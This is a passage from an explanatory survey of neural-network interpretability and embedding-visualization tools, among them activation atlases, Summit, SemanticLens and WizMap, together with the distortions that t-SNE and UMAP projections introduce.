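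The summary can also mislead even when the scores it combines are right. *Summarize with Caution* reports interviews with ten developers who used interpretability tools. All ten relied on rankings by average absolute score somewhere in their work, although some knew that such rankings neglect rare but powerful features. Other summaries of the same scores, such as the range (the highest score minus the lowest), give a different order. In the earlier example, the feature that adds 50 points to one prediction in 1,000 has a range of 50, so it moves ahead of the feature that always adds 0.1, whose range is zero. Both orders are valid, because the average shows what the model relies on most of the time, while the range shows where to look for odd cases and bugs.

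The researchers then showed seven developers the usual ranking, asked them about the model, and let them reconsider their answers with rankings by four different statistics. The developers used the extra rankings, for example to decide what to debug next. They also became less sure that they understood the model, which was probably an improvement, given how much the single ranking had left out. They worried most about the time needed to compare several rankings, since they had turned to the tool for a quick impression.

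## Maps and graphs of an image classifier's activations

SP-LIME, SpRAy and GAM summarize attributions, which show where a model's evidence came from but not what the model detected there. A heatmap may highlight the rider on a horse without showing whether the network responded to a person, a helmet or a saddle. The activations of the inner layers can help show which it was. In 2019 two teams built overviews of these activations, both for the image classifier InceptionV1 and the ImageNet dataset. One team made *activation atlases*, which are maps of whole layers, and the other built Summit, which draws a graph for each class.

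InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. It has nine main layers, named mixed3a through mixed5b. Each layer applies hundreds of pattern detectors, or *channels*, to every patch of the image, producing one number per channel at each position. Activation atlases use the list of numbers from all channels at one position, which describes a single patch. Summit uses the numbers from one channel across all positions, which form a small map of where that channel's pattern occurs.

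### Feature visualization

Both systems turn these numbers into pictures with a method that *Feature Visualization* (Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, 2017) explains in detail. The method starts with an image of random noise and a target, such as a high activation for one channel. For every pixel, the program calculates how much a small change would raise that activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats these steps many times without changing the network.

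Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after such changes can build up. A third is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generative model.

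Collecting the photographs that activate a channel most is simpler than synthesizing an image, but the photographs also contain things that merely tend to appear alongside the pattern the channel responds to. A synthesized image, however, usually shows only one extreme example of that pattern. The image for one channel looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and required them to differ, some had no eyes, and the channel turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. It even responded to a spoon of a similar texture and colour.

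Other channels respond to a mixture of things. One responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, which suggests that single channels are not always the right unit to study.

There is also some doubt about how well synthesized images explain a network's behaviour on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that ordinary networks process synthesized images along largely different paths from natural ones. *VITAL* (2025), which proposes a newer way to synthesize images, gave four examples in which images from an earlier method, MACO, strongly activated unrelated concepts.

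### Building an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted to show combinations of channels that actually occur together. They compare channels to the letters of the alphabet, which say less about English than its words do. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a million random training images through the network and, for each image, record the activations at one random position, avoiding the edges. This gives a million lists of numbers, each perhaps 512 long.
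2. Project the lists onto two coordinates with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the resulting map, and average the original lists of all the patches in each cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each average and put it in its cell. The size of the cell can show how many patches it contains.

The usual way to synthesize an image for a list v is to maximize the dot product h · v, where h is the list of activations that the image produces at a given position. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.) The trouble is that an image can score well simply by producing very large activations. Carter and colleagues therefore maximized

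(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ × ‖v‖)ⁿ

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows. This equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it gives more weight to pointing in the right direction.

For example, let v have length 1 and n be 2. An image whose activations have length 10 and point 60 degrees away from v has a dot product of 5 with v. Another, whose activations have length 4 and point exactly along v, has a dot product of 4. Under the new formula, the first scores 5 × 0.5² = 1.25 and the second scores 4, so the second ranks higher. The pictures also improved when the researchers rescaled the activations to even out their spread in different directions, though they did not fully understand why.

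Each cell also carries the name of the class it supports most. To find it, the researchers estimated how much each patch contributed to the network's raw score for a class, known as the *logit*:

attribution of h to class c = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The gradient ∇ₕ logit_c gives, for each channel, the rate at which the class score changes as that channel's activation increases. If a patch activates two channels at 3 and 1, and the rates are 0.5 and −0.2, its attribution is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.3. The cell's attribution is the average over its patches. The calculation is straightforward in the last layer because the class scores depend linearly on the activations there. In earlier layers it is an approximation, and in the earliest ones the attributions are so small that the class names are fairly arbitrary.

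### What the atlas of InceptionV1 contains

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, has animal heads at the top left. The images below them show fur, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which turns gradually into beaches and water. Text, people and round fruit are in other areas.

The class names show which patterns the network reuses. Patches of sea support "seashore", but also "starfish" and "sea lion", even though no animal is visible in them. Lakes and oceans are mixed together. Few ImageNet classes are about people, but the atlas has a region of people that supports classes for things they use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Skin colour in this region is fairly uniform, and the researchers suspected that this was due to the training photographs.

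Some routes across the map also seem meaningful. One leads from a single fruit to many, and another from one person to a crowd. The researchers warn that they found these routes after making the flat map, and that a path that looks smooth there may not be smooth among the original activations, because projections distort distance.

The patterns become more specific in later layers. Mixed4a has one vague region of mammals, while mixed4b separates people from other animals. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate patterns that both support the class "sandbar", but by mixed5b, the last layer, a single pattern combines them.

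The class "fireboat" is the clearest example of how the network assembles a class from parts. Carter and colleagues faded each cell in proportion to how little it contributed to that class. In mixed4d, an earlier layer than mixed5b, the cells still visible showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The two classes differed in this layer mainly in their setting, with water around fireboats and buildings around streetcars. The researchers say they chose these examples for brevity, so they illustrate what a reader can find but don't measure how often the maps are this clear.

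### The baseball and the grey whale

An atlas of a whole layer contains far more than is needed to study a single class, so Carter and colleagues also made atlases from only the patches that contribute to one class. In a Google post with the same title, Carter (2019) describes a "red fox" atlas that contains pointed ears and white snouts but also snowy backgrounds, and an "ibex" atlas that includes rocky hillsides as well as horns.

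The choice of patches affects what the atlas shows. If the atlas includes only patches that support "snorkel" more than any other class, it leaves out the fish that often accompany snorkellers. It includes the fish if patches are chosen by the size of their contribution to "snorkel".

To compare two classes, the researchers placed each patch further left or right according to which class it supported. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed what looked like a baseball on the shark side. The network seemed to use the same pattern for a ball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball".

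The pair "snorkel" and "scuba diver" had a similar oddity. The network appeared to recognize air tanks with a pattern it otherwise used for steam locomotives. The network also used noodles to distinguish "wok" from "frying pan", but pasting noodles onto a frying pan had a weaker effect.

For a broader test, the researchers took ten sample patches for each pair of classes, including the one they had already tried, and ran them on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image. They also compared every patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did not work merely by covering up evidence for the original class.

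The researchers predicted an error from the atlas and then produced it, which is good evidence that the atlas can reveal real shortcuts. But the rates apply to patches that people picked as promising, on a single network. Carter and colleagues say that many comparisons suggest no such patch, and that patches an algorithm designs to fool a network work far more reliably. The atlas was useful here because it helped find a weakness that nobody knew to look for.

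### How an atlas depends on its sample and grid

An atlas contains only patterns that occur in the sampled images. Carter and colleagues sampled from the training set to see what the network had learned from it. An atlas made from photographs of kitchens would have no region for the sea, even if the network recognizes the sea well. The researchers suggest using this dependence to study an unfamiliar dataset, by running it through a known network to get a kind of histogram of the patterns in the data that the network can detect.

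They found that 100,000 patches were often enough for a good atlas, but this probably holds only for common patterns. Suppose a cue appears in 1 photograph in 1,000 and fills one of 200 positions there. A sample of a million patches would include it about five times. If the atlas had 1,000 cells, the average cell would hold 1,000 patches, and five unusual ones would barely affect its picture.

Grid cells that are too large can also hide important patterns in their averages. Some of the researchers' atlases use smaller cells as the reader zooms in. The choice between UMAP and t-SNE, and the settings of either, can change the map considerably. Grouping the activations with a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means would guarantee that each average lies close to activations the network really produces. The researchers tried this but found the pictures harder to interpret.

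Atlases are also hard to compare. Similar patterns appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers, so a reader has to find them again on each map. The researchers say it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of even two slightly different models. This makes an atlas a poor tool for checking what changed after retraining. Making an atlas takes between several minutes and several hours.

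### How Summit builds its graphs

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) argued in *SUMMIT* that earlier overviews, including activation atlases, ignored the connections between layers, relied on random samples or needed a lot of computation. Their system covers all 1.2 million images and follows each class through the whole network.

Summit first finds the channels that matter for a class. For every image, it records the highest value that each channel reaches anywhere in the image. It uses the maximum because averaging would weaken the signal from a pattern that fills only a small part of the image. Summit then divides each channel's value by the total for its layer, and takes channels in descending order for as long as their combined share stays within 3%. If the top three have shares of 1.4%, 1.1% and 0.9%, it records the first two. This is more complicated than taking a fixed number of channels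 per image, but it accounts for some images activating one channel very strongly and others activating many about equally.

Each layer has a table of results, with a row for each class and a column for each channel. Each entry is the number of images in that class for which that channel was among the top channels.

The next step measures how strongly the channels in one layer influence those in the next. A convolutional layer like those in InceptionV1 computes each channel as a sum:

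Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + X₃ ∗ K₃ⱼ + …

Here X₁, X₂ and so on are the maps from the previous layer's channels, Yⱼ is the map for channel j, each K is a small learned filter, and ∗ means sliding the filter across the map. Each term is therefore a map of one earlier channel's contribution to channel j. Summit takes the highest value in that map as the strength of the influence, and for each channel j it records the five strongest influences in each image. It then counts how often each pair of channels occurs among the images of a class.

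Together these counts describe a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections, which is far too many to read. To select the important ones, Hohman and colleagues used Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. In its general form, it gives each channel a score that satisfies

scoreⱼ = (1 − d) × pⱼ + d × (sum over i of scoreᵢ × wᵢⱼ / wᵢ)

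where pⱼ reflects how often channel j was a top channel for the class, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j, wᵢ is the total weight of the connections leaving i, and d is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A channel scores highly if it is often among the top channels itself or has strong connections from other high-scoring channels. Because the scores depend on each other, the algorithm starts with a guess and recalculates them repeatedly, in this case 100 times.

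Finally, Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to 7.5% of that layer's total score, and draws them as a graph of synthesized images. The size of an image shows how often its channel was among the top ones, and thicker lines show stronger influences. Pointing at a channel shows the ten dataset patches that activate it most.

PageRank takes about 30 seconds per class. The whole procedure takes a few minutes for a single class on one processor, and it took under 24 hours for all 1,000 classes on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

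### The tench and the people holding it

InceptionV1 accurately classifies photographs of the tench, a yellow-brown fish. But the first layers of the model's graph for tench have no channels for fish or water and many for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish and scales first appear in the layer mixed4d, and even these respond to the fish's body and not to its eyes, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues looked at the photographs and found that most show a person holding up a tench, presumably after catching it.

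They then checked the lionfish, which people rarely hold and whose spines are venomous. Its graph had no channels for people. It had channels for stripes and long quills, which led to a channel for orange fish in water, but few channels for parts of a fish.

The researchers conclude that the "tench" prediction depends on a pattern of hands holding fish. The photographs and the contrast with the lionfish make this plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the baseball because the researchers did not report testing whether removing the hands from a picture changed the prediction. Summit counts strong activations and the influences between them, but a channel can be strongly active without having much effect on the final score. Because Summit takes the highest value in each map, its counts also favour contributions that raise an activation over those that lower it.

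Five other channels were highly active for every class, so they appeared important in many graphs, but they responded to irrelevant features. One, for example, responded to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues excluded all five and recalculated every graph.

Summit also includes a map of the 1,000 classes, which places two classes close together if they share many top channels. Each layer's map starts from the positions in the previous layer's map, so a reader can follow a class from layer to layer, which an activation atlas does not allow. The class "horsecart" begins near machines such as harvesters and snowploughs, moves towards bison and oxen in the middle layers, and then returns to the machines. A reader can also compare the graphs of two similar classes. The graphs for black and brown bears share most of their early channels, then separate into channels for fur and faces of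 different colours.

### What each system keeps and loses

| | Activation atlas | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | one random patch from each of a million images | the highest value of every channel for every image |
| Unit | an average of similar patches across all channels | a single channel |
| What one display covers | one layer, with all classes | one class, across all main layers |
| Connections between layers | lost | counted for each class |
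| Which channels are active at the same position | kept, before averaging | lost |
| Class labels | not needed to draw the map | needed to count the images |

The atlas is better suited to finding patterns that several classes share, such as the stitching and the teeth, because it places patches by their activations and ignores their labels. In Summit, a reader would have to open the graphs for sharks and baseballs and notice that the same channel appears in both. Summit also treats two channels as equally important whether they respond to the same spot or to opposite corners of an image. Because its units are single channels, it sometimes gives prominence to one that responds to a mixture of things, like the channel for animal faces and cars.

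Unlike an atlas, Summit shows how patterns combine. An atlas can show windows, cranes and water in one layer and a fireboat in a later one, but the reader has to guess that the first three help the model detect the fireboat.

Although Summit uses every image, it is still insensitive to rare cues. An ImageNet class has about 1,200 training images on average. A cue that appears in 2% of them would add only 24 to a channel's count, compared with several hundred for a typical pattern, and would probably not reach the final graph. The source tag in the horse photographs was far more common, so it would have been more likely to appear there.

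Neither project tested its tool in a controlled user study. Hohman and colleagues showed Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned longer studies, while the evidence for atlases comes from their inventors' own use.

### Returning to individual images with ChannelExplorer

An average over thousands of patches or images is little help for finding one bad label. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a tool that keeps every image separate. The tool reduces each channel's map to one number, by default the sum of all values above a threshold, and then offers three views of any layer.

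One view of the classifier's activations is a scatterplot with one dot per image. Another is a table that compares the most active channels of every pair of images by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of channels the images share divided by the number that appear in either. If two images each have ten top channels and share six, the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. Because the table uses the channels directly, it avoids the scatterplot's distortions. A third view is a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image, similar to the table in ActiVis, a tool from 2018. A channel that recognizes one class appears as a dark stripe across that class's columns.

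In one test, the researchers loaded 50 ImageNet photographs labelled "tiger cat" into the tool. The dots formed two groups, one of which showed mislabelled tigers. Photographs of oxen also formed two groups, musk oxen and bulls, and photographs of bison split by cold and warm surroundings. The researchers split both classes and retrained the last layer to recognize 1,002 classes instead of 1,000, with no loss of accuracy.

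They also used the heatmap to find channels that do not help distinguish classes. Removing the lowest-ranked 74% did not lower the network's mean average precision on ImageNet. But two standard automatic methods, which removed 40% of the weights in the layers of another network, gave comparable accuracy, so this result is not strong evidence that the heatmap is needed for pruning.

Nine graduate students tried the tool with 25 photographs from five classes. All nine agreed that the network confused the two kinds of shark most, but their answers varied widely when the researchers asked which layers were responsible. The researchers concluded that the tool can narrow down the location of a fault but not pinpoint it.

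ChannelExplorer works best with about 100 images per class or fewer, because its views become too crowded with more. A person could look through that many photographs directly, so the tool is mainly useful for linking them to layers and channels. It also does not suit transformers, which many newer vision models use.

### Searching and comparing neurons with SemanticLens

Another weakness of activation atlases is that two models' maps have no common coordinates. SemanticLens addresses this by placing the neurons of different models in the same space. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues presented it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025. Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute behind SemanticLens, offers a live demonstration. Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek worked on both SemanticLens and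 SpRAy.

For each neuron, the method collects the images that activate it most (30 were enough for ImageNet) and crops them to the relevant part. It then runs the crops through CLIP, a separate model that gives similar embeddings to pictures and the texts that describe them. The neuron's position is the average of these embeddings:

position of neuron k = (1/m) × (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(x_m))

where x₁ to x_m are the crops and F is the CLIP model. A user can then search for neurons by typing a phrase such as "watermark". The program looks for neurons whose positions are close to the embedding of that phrase, after subtracting their similarity to an empty phrase. With UMAP, it can also draw all the neurons of a layer as a map.

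To compare two models, the method finds the closest match in the second model for every neuron in the first, and averages the similarities. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50, an image classifier, one trained for longer than the other. The less trained version recognized the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop, partly with a neuron that it also used for mops, while the version trained for longer had a neuron specific to the breed.

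The researchers also examined why the better-trained version labels a picture "ox". Some of the relevant neurons responded to horns and fur, but others responded to carts, palm trees and Indian people, which often appear in the dataset's photographs of oxen. To test this, the researchers generated pictures of these things without an ox and measured how well the "ox" score separated them from real photographs of oxen, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a person, a palm tree or a cart alone, the result was above 0.98. With all three together, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The network was therefore using the background, although it still gave most real oxen higher scores. The researchers checked 26 other classes in the same way and found that the network used background or misleading features for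 all of them.

Finding such neurons does not necessarily make the model easy to correct. In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, researchers found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images. But when the researchers tinted pictures of harmless skin red, accuracy on them still fell by more than 20%, presumably because other neurons carried some of the same information. Only retraining with artificially altered pictures made the network much less sensitive to these features.

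The map also has a limitation similar to ExCritique's, because its positions come from CLIP, not the model under study. Dreyer and colleagues note that CLIP may represent zebra stripes and boarfish stripes similarly even if a classifier needs to treat them very differently. Each position is also based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, so it shows little about what the neuron does at lower activations.

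### Atlases and galleries for newer vision models

Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches that exchange information, so methods for older networks do not carry over directly. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) adapted activation atlases to UNI, a transformer for microscope images of tissue, in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*. They recorded one list of activations for each image, arranged the lists with t-SNE, and averaged those in each cell of a grid, which was 10 × 10 for nine types of colorectal tissue and 20 × 20 for cancers. For each cell, they synthesized an image by minimizing the squared distance between the image's activations and the cell's average. After inspecting all 24 layers, they chose layer 14 because earlier layers separated the tissues poorly and later ones broke them into fragments.

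Four pathologists then independently named the tissue or cancer in each cell. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Agreement was 0.58 for the nine tissue types. For cancers, it fell from 0.82, with the smallest set of cancers and all adenocarcinomas (cancers of glandular tissue) counted as one group, to 0.11, with all eleven cancers as separate classes.

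Gustav and colleagues attribute much of this to similarities between the cancers themselves, since the pathologists also disagreed more about real images of them. That is plausible, but it means a reader cannot tell from a blurred region of the atlas alone whether the network confuses two cancers or the picture is hard to read. The study also measured agreement among the experts, who could agree with each other and still be wrong about what the network detects.

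Other recent overviews map learned features instead of patches. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels, and published them as an interactive map. They coloured each feature by how much it contributed to classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. Classification used features from all over the map, while the other two tasks relied on smaller groups. Some classification features were active everywhere in a picture except on the object. Someone who saw only the highlighted patches could easily mistake these for ordinary background detectors.

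*DisParQ* (2026), which learns concepts for parts of objects from vision models, comes with a gallery of real photographs. Each concept has a card showing example images, the regions where it occurs, the number of images that contain it and their main classes. Opening a photograph shows its concepts in order of strength, each with the training images that match it best. This makes it easy to check a concept against examples, but the gallery has only three photographs per class, so many less typical ones will be missing.

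## Interactive maps of millions of embeddings

Each picture in an activation atlas averages many image patches, so a reader can't open the patches one by one. A simpler kind of map gives every item in a dataset, such as a text or a photograph, its own dot. The reader can pan around the map, zoom in to see more specific labels, search for a word, and open the item behind any dot.

### From texts to a labelled map

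Wang, Hohman and Chau (2023) demonstrated their tool, *WIZMAP*, on 63,000 papers on language processing published between 1980 and 2022. The language model MPNet turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers, and UMAP reduced each embedding to two coordinates.

With so many dots, those in the busiest parts of the map merge into solid blots. WizMap therefore estimates the density of dots at each point of a 200 × 200 grid and draws contour lines, like those on a hiking map. The density at a grid point is the average of bell-shaped curves, one centred on each dot, so nearby dots count most.

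For the labels, WizMap divides the map into four equal squares, each of those into four smaller squares, and so on. It treats all the texts in one square, or tile, as a single long document and looks for words that are frequent there but rare elsewhere. The method adapts a standard score called TF-IDF, which in its usual form is

score of word w in tile t = (occurrences of w in t) × log(number of tiles / number of tiles that contain w)

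Suppose there are 64 tiles. In one of them, the word "model" occurs 500 times, but it appears in all 64 tiles, so its score is 500 × log(1) = 0. "Translation" occurs 60 times in the same tile and appears in 16 tiles, so it scores 60 × log(4), or about 83. "Sarcasm" occurs 40 times there and appears in only two tiles, so it scores 40 × log(32), or about 139, and comes first in the label.

WizMap gets the word counts for a large tile by adding the counts for the four tiles inside it, so it has to count the words only once. As the reader zooms in, it switches to the labels of smaller tiles. For pictures, it shows those closest to the tile's centre instead of words. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three zoom levels took about 55 seconds on a MacBook Pro.

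On the map of abstracts, translation papers are at the top right, and papers on summarization and medical language processing are lower down. An animation by year shows work on grammar declining, question answering growing, and small clusters on sarcasm, humour and hate speech appearing in recent years.

Wang and colleagues say that the labels are sensitive to tile size. One reason is that tile edges don't follow the groups in the data, so a topic may be split between two tiles. A large tile can also hide a small topic. In the example above, a word that occurs ten times, all in the same tile, scores 10 × log(64), or about 42. It would rank below "sarcasm" and "translation", so a reader might not see it without zooming in.

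### Embedding Atlas and similar tools

Researchers at Apple added automatic grouping and linked charts. *EMBEDDING ATLAS* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) uses 196,630 wine reviews as its example. A user drags a file into a web browser and chooses the column containing the reviews. The program computes the embeddings, projects them with UMAP, groups the dots by their density on the map, and labels the groups.

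The map appears beside a table of the data and a chart for each column, such as country, price and score. Selecting data in one view filters all the others. For instance, choosing the United States, France and Italy highlights 140,732 reviews. The user can also search the reviews or find the ones most similar to a given review.

The charts can help explain a pattern on the map. When Ren and colleagues coloured the dots by country, the map showed clusters of wines by region, and their hypothetical analyst guessed that wines from the same region taste alike. But the same clusters could appear because the reviews name the region, so she would still have to read some reviews to check.

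On a laptop with an M1 Pro chip, Embedding Atlas drew 4 million dots at 60 frames per second, which looks smooth, and more than 10 million at 25. Both counts exceed the number of pixels in the map, which was 2.56 million (1,600 by 1,600). With that many dots, a reader needs the contours and labels to decide where to zoom in.

Several other tools do part of this work:

- The Embedding Projector (2016), which comes with the machine-learning software TensorFlow, lets a user rotate a projection and inspect the neighbours of any dot.
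- Nomic Atlas (2023) is a commercial service that runs on remote servers. It uses its developer's own embedding models and can search by words or by similarity.
- Latent Scope (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to improve search and clustering.

Ren and colleagues compared these tools with their own, Embedding Atlas, and found that none of the others fully supported automatic labels, density contours and live search together. However, two of Embedding Atlas's developers made the comparison, using a list of features they had designed it to have. Neither they nor WizMap's developers ran a user study, so the evidence for both tools is mostly about speed and scale.

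### How t-SNE and UMAP choose positions

Both algorithms try to keep each item close to its nearest neighbours and give little weight to larger distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the formulas for t-SNE. For each item i, the algorithm gives every other item j a weight that falls quickly with the distance between their embeddings:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum over all k ≠ i of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²))

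The weights for each item add up to 1. The algorithm chooses a separate width σᵢ for each item so that every item spreads its weight over roughly the same number of neighbours. This number is a setting called the *perplexity*, and it is often 30. The algorithm then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of items, which gives one number Pᵢⱼ per pair.

Closeness on the map has its own formula, where yᵢ is the position of dot i:

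Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (sum of the same expression over all pairs)

The algorithm moves the dots in small steps to reduce the total of Pᵢⱼ × log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ). A pair of close neighbours that lie far apart on the map adds a lot to this total, so the algorithm pulls them together. Because all the Qs must add up to 1, bringing one pair closer lowers the Q of every other pair, which pushes dots apart. The process stops when no small move reduces the total, even if a very different arrangement would be better.

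UMAP, which *UMAP* (2018) introduced, works in a similar way. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) gives its weight for each of an item's k nearest neighbours as

v(j|i) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d is the distance and ρᵢ is the distance from item i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. After combining the two weights for each pair into one number v, UMAP minimizes the sum over all pairs of

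v × log(v / w) + (1 − v) × log((1 − v) / (1 − w))

where w is close to 1 for dots that lie together on the map and close to 0 for dots far apart. The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. A review by 21 researchers, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, explains that UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which is why its clusters look tighter.

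### Why sizes, distances and gaps can mislead

A cluster's size on the map is a poor guide to how varied its contents are. Both algorithms adjust their scale to each item's surroundings, so a cluster whose members are ten times further apart than another's can get the same weights and appear the same size. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) generated two clusters of 500 points with spreads of 10 and 1. UMAP drew them at about the same size, even though the data were already two-dimensional and needed no reduction.

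Distances between clusters are unreliable for a different reason. In t-SNE, an item at a distance of 10σᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²². At 20σᵢ the weight is even smaller, but both are practically zero, so the weights carry almost no information about which of two distant clusters is further away. Two neighbouring clusters on the wine map are therefore not necessarily more alike than two at opposite edges.

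An empty gap on a map may not exist in the original data either. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random over a plane in three-dimensional space. An accurate map would show an even scatter, but t-SNE produced patterns that were not in the data. Two common quality scores differed little between this map and an accurate one, because most points still had roughly the right neighbours.

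Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can make weak clusters look strong. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out, so the map stays the same. Suppose that the distance between items is 1 within a cluster and 3 across clusters. Adding 99 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives 100 and 108, or distances of 10 and about 10.4. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE draws the same map. The order of the neighbours is also unchanged, so the map can still show correctly which items are nearest, but not how much nearer they are.

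They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one dot far away from all the others. Even the most isolated item has a total weight of 1 divided among its neighbours, which pull it towards them. In experiments on real and artificial data, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for unusual inputs as lone dots.

### How large the distortion is

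The best-known dispute about these maps comes from biology, where researchers use them to sort cells by the activity of their genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share nothing, was consistently above 0.7. This means that cells kept, on average, fewer than 14 of their 30 neighbours.

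They also ranked the cell types by their distance from each other. These rankings had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data, and some were reversed. To show how little the shapes might mean, they built a program that arranges the cells in the outline of an elephant. By their two measures, the elephant was about as faithful as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good when used to explore data.

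Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures assessed only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They instead checked whether a dot's neighbours on the map belonged to the same cell type. This was true more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% for the elephant. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured maps with clear clusters, but they reached the same conclusion with simulated cells whose types were known.

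Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and are unsuitable for calculations. Lause and colleagues found that the maps kept less than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, so they defend the maps only on the grounds that a cell's neighbours on the map are usually the same type of cell.

The losses can be greater for text. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. On average, t-SNE kept 26% of a paragraph's ten nearest neighbours and UMAP kept 8%. The clusters still matched recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics. A map like this is useful for seeing which subjects a collection contains, but poor for finding the texts most similar to a given one, which is better done by searching the original embeddings.

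### Checking a pattern on the map

The same search can test whether a gap between two groups on the map is real. The reader can pick some items from one group and list their nearest neighbours by the original embeddings. If many of those neighbours belong to the other group, the gap is probably an artefact of the projection. De Bodt and colleagues advise against computing clusters from the flat map, because the clusters would inherit its errors. Embedding Atlas groups dots by their positions on the flat map, so its groups are better treated as labels for the picture than as findings about the data.

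Another check is to run the projection again. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows one class splitting another in two on a UMAP map, but not when UMAP is run again with the same settings. A pattern that disappears on a second run deserves little trust, but one that persists isn't necessarily real, since the algorithm may produce the same error each time, as with the clusters of equal size.

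Some tools show the distortion on the map itself. *Pattern or Artifact?* (2024) describes one that colours each dot by how well the map preserves its neighbourhood. *t-viSNE* (2020) describes another that can colour dots by their original density, restoring some of the information t-SNE removes. Sankaran and colleagues draw an ellipse at each dot, larger where the map has stretched distances and longest in the direction stretched most. In their example with two clusters, the tighter cluster had the larger ellipses, which shows that UMAP had spread it out.

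Ros and colleagues measure the gaps directly. They connect the dots into triangles that cover the map, then compare each triangle with the one that the same three items form in the original data. If a is the triangle's share of the total area on the map and b is its share in the original data, then

deformation = (a − b) / (the larger of a and b)

A triangle that takes up 2% of the map but only 0.5% of the original area has a deformation of 0.75. The program colours stretched triangles red, compressed ones blue and undistorted ones yellow. A red gap is wider on the map than it should be. The method is fast enough for large datasets, but it adds another layer for the reader to interpret.

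### Which model the map describes

Even a map without distortion would describe only the model that produced the embeddings, as with the maps in ExCritique and SemanticLens. The wine map would not show how a model trained to predict wine scores arranges the reviews, since that model might ignore most of their content.

*Embedding Comparator* (Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, 2022) compares two sets of emoji embeddings, one learned from written descriptions of the emojis and the other made from their raw pixels. Most emojis had almost entirely different neighbours in the two sets, which shows how much the choice of embedding matters. For example, the baseball's neighbours included a football and a golf flag in the description-based set, but a speech bubble and a bowl of rice, which have similar shapes and colours, in the pixel-based set.

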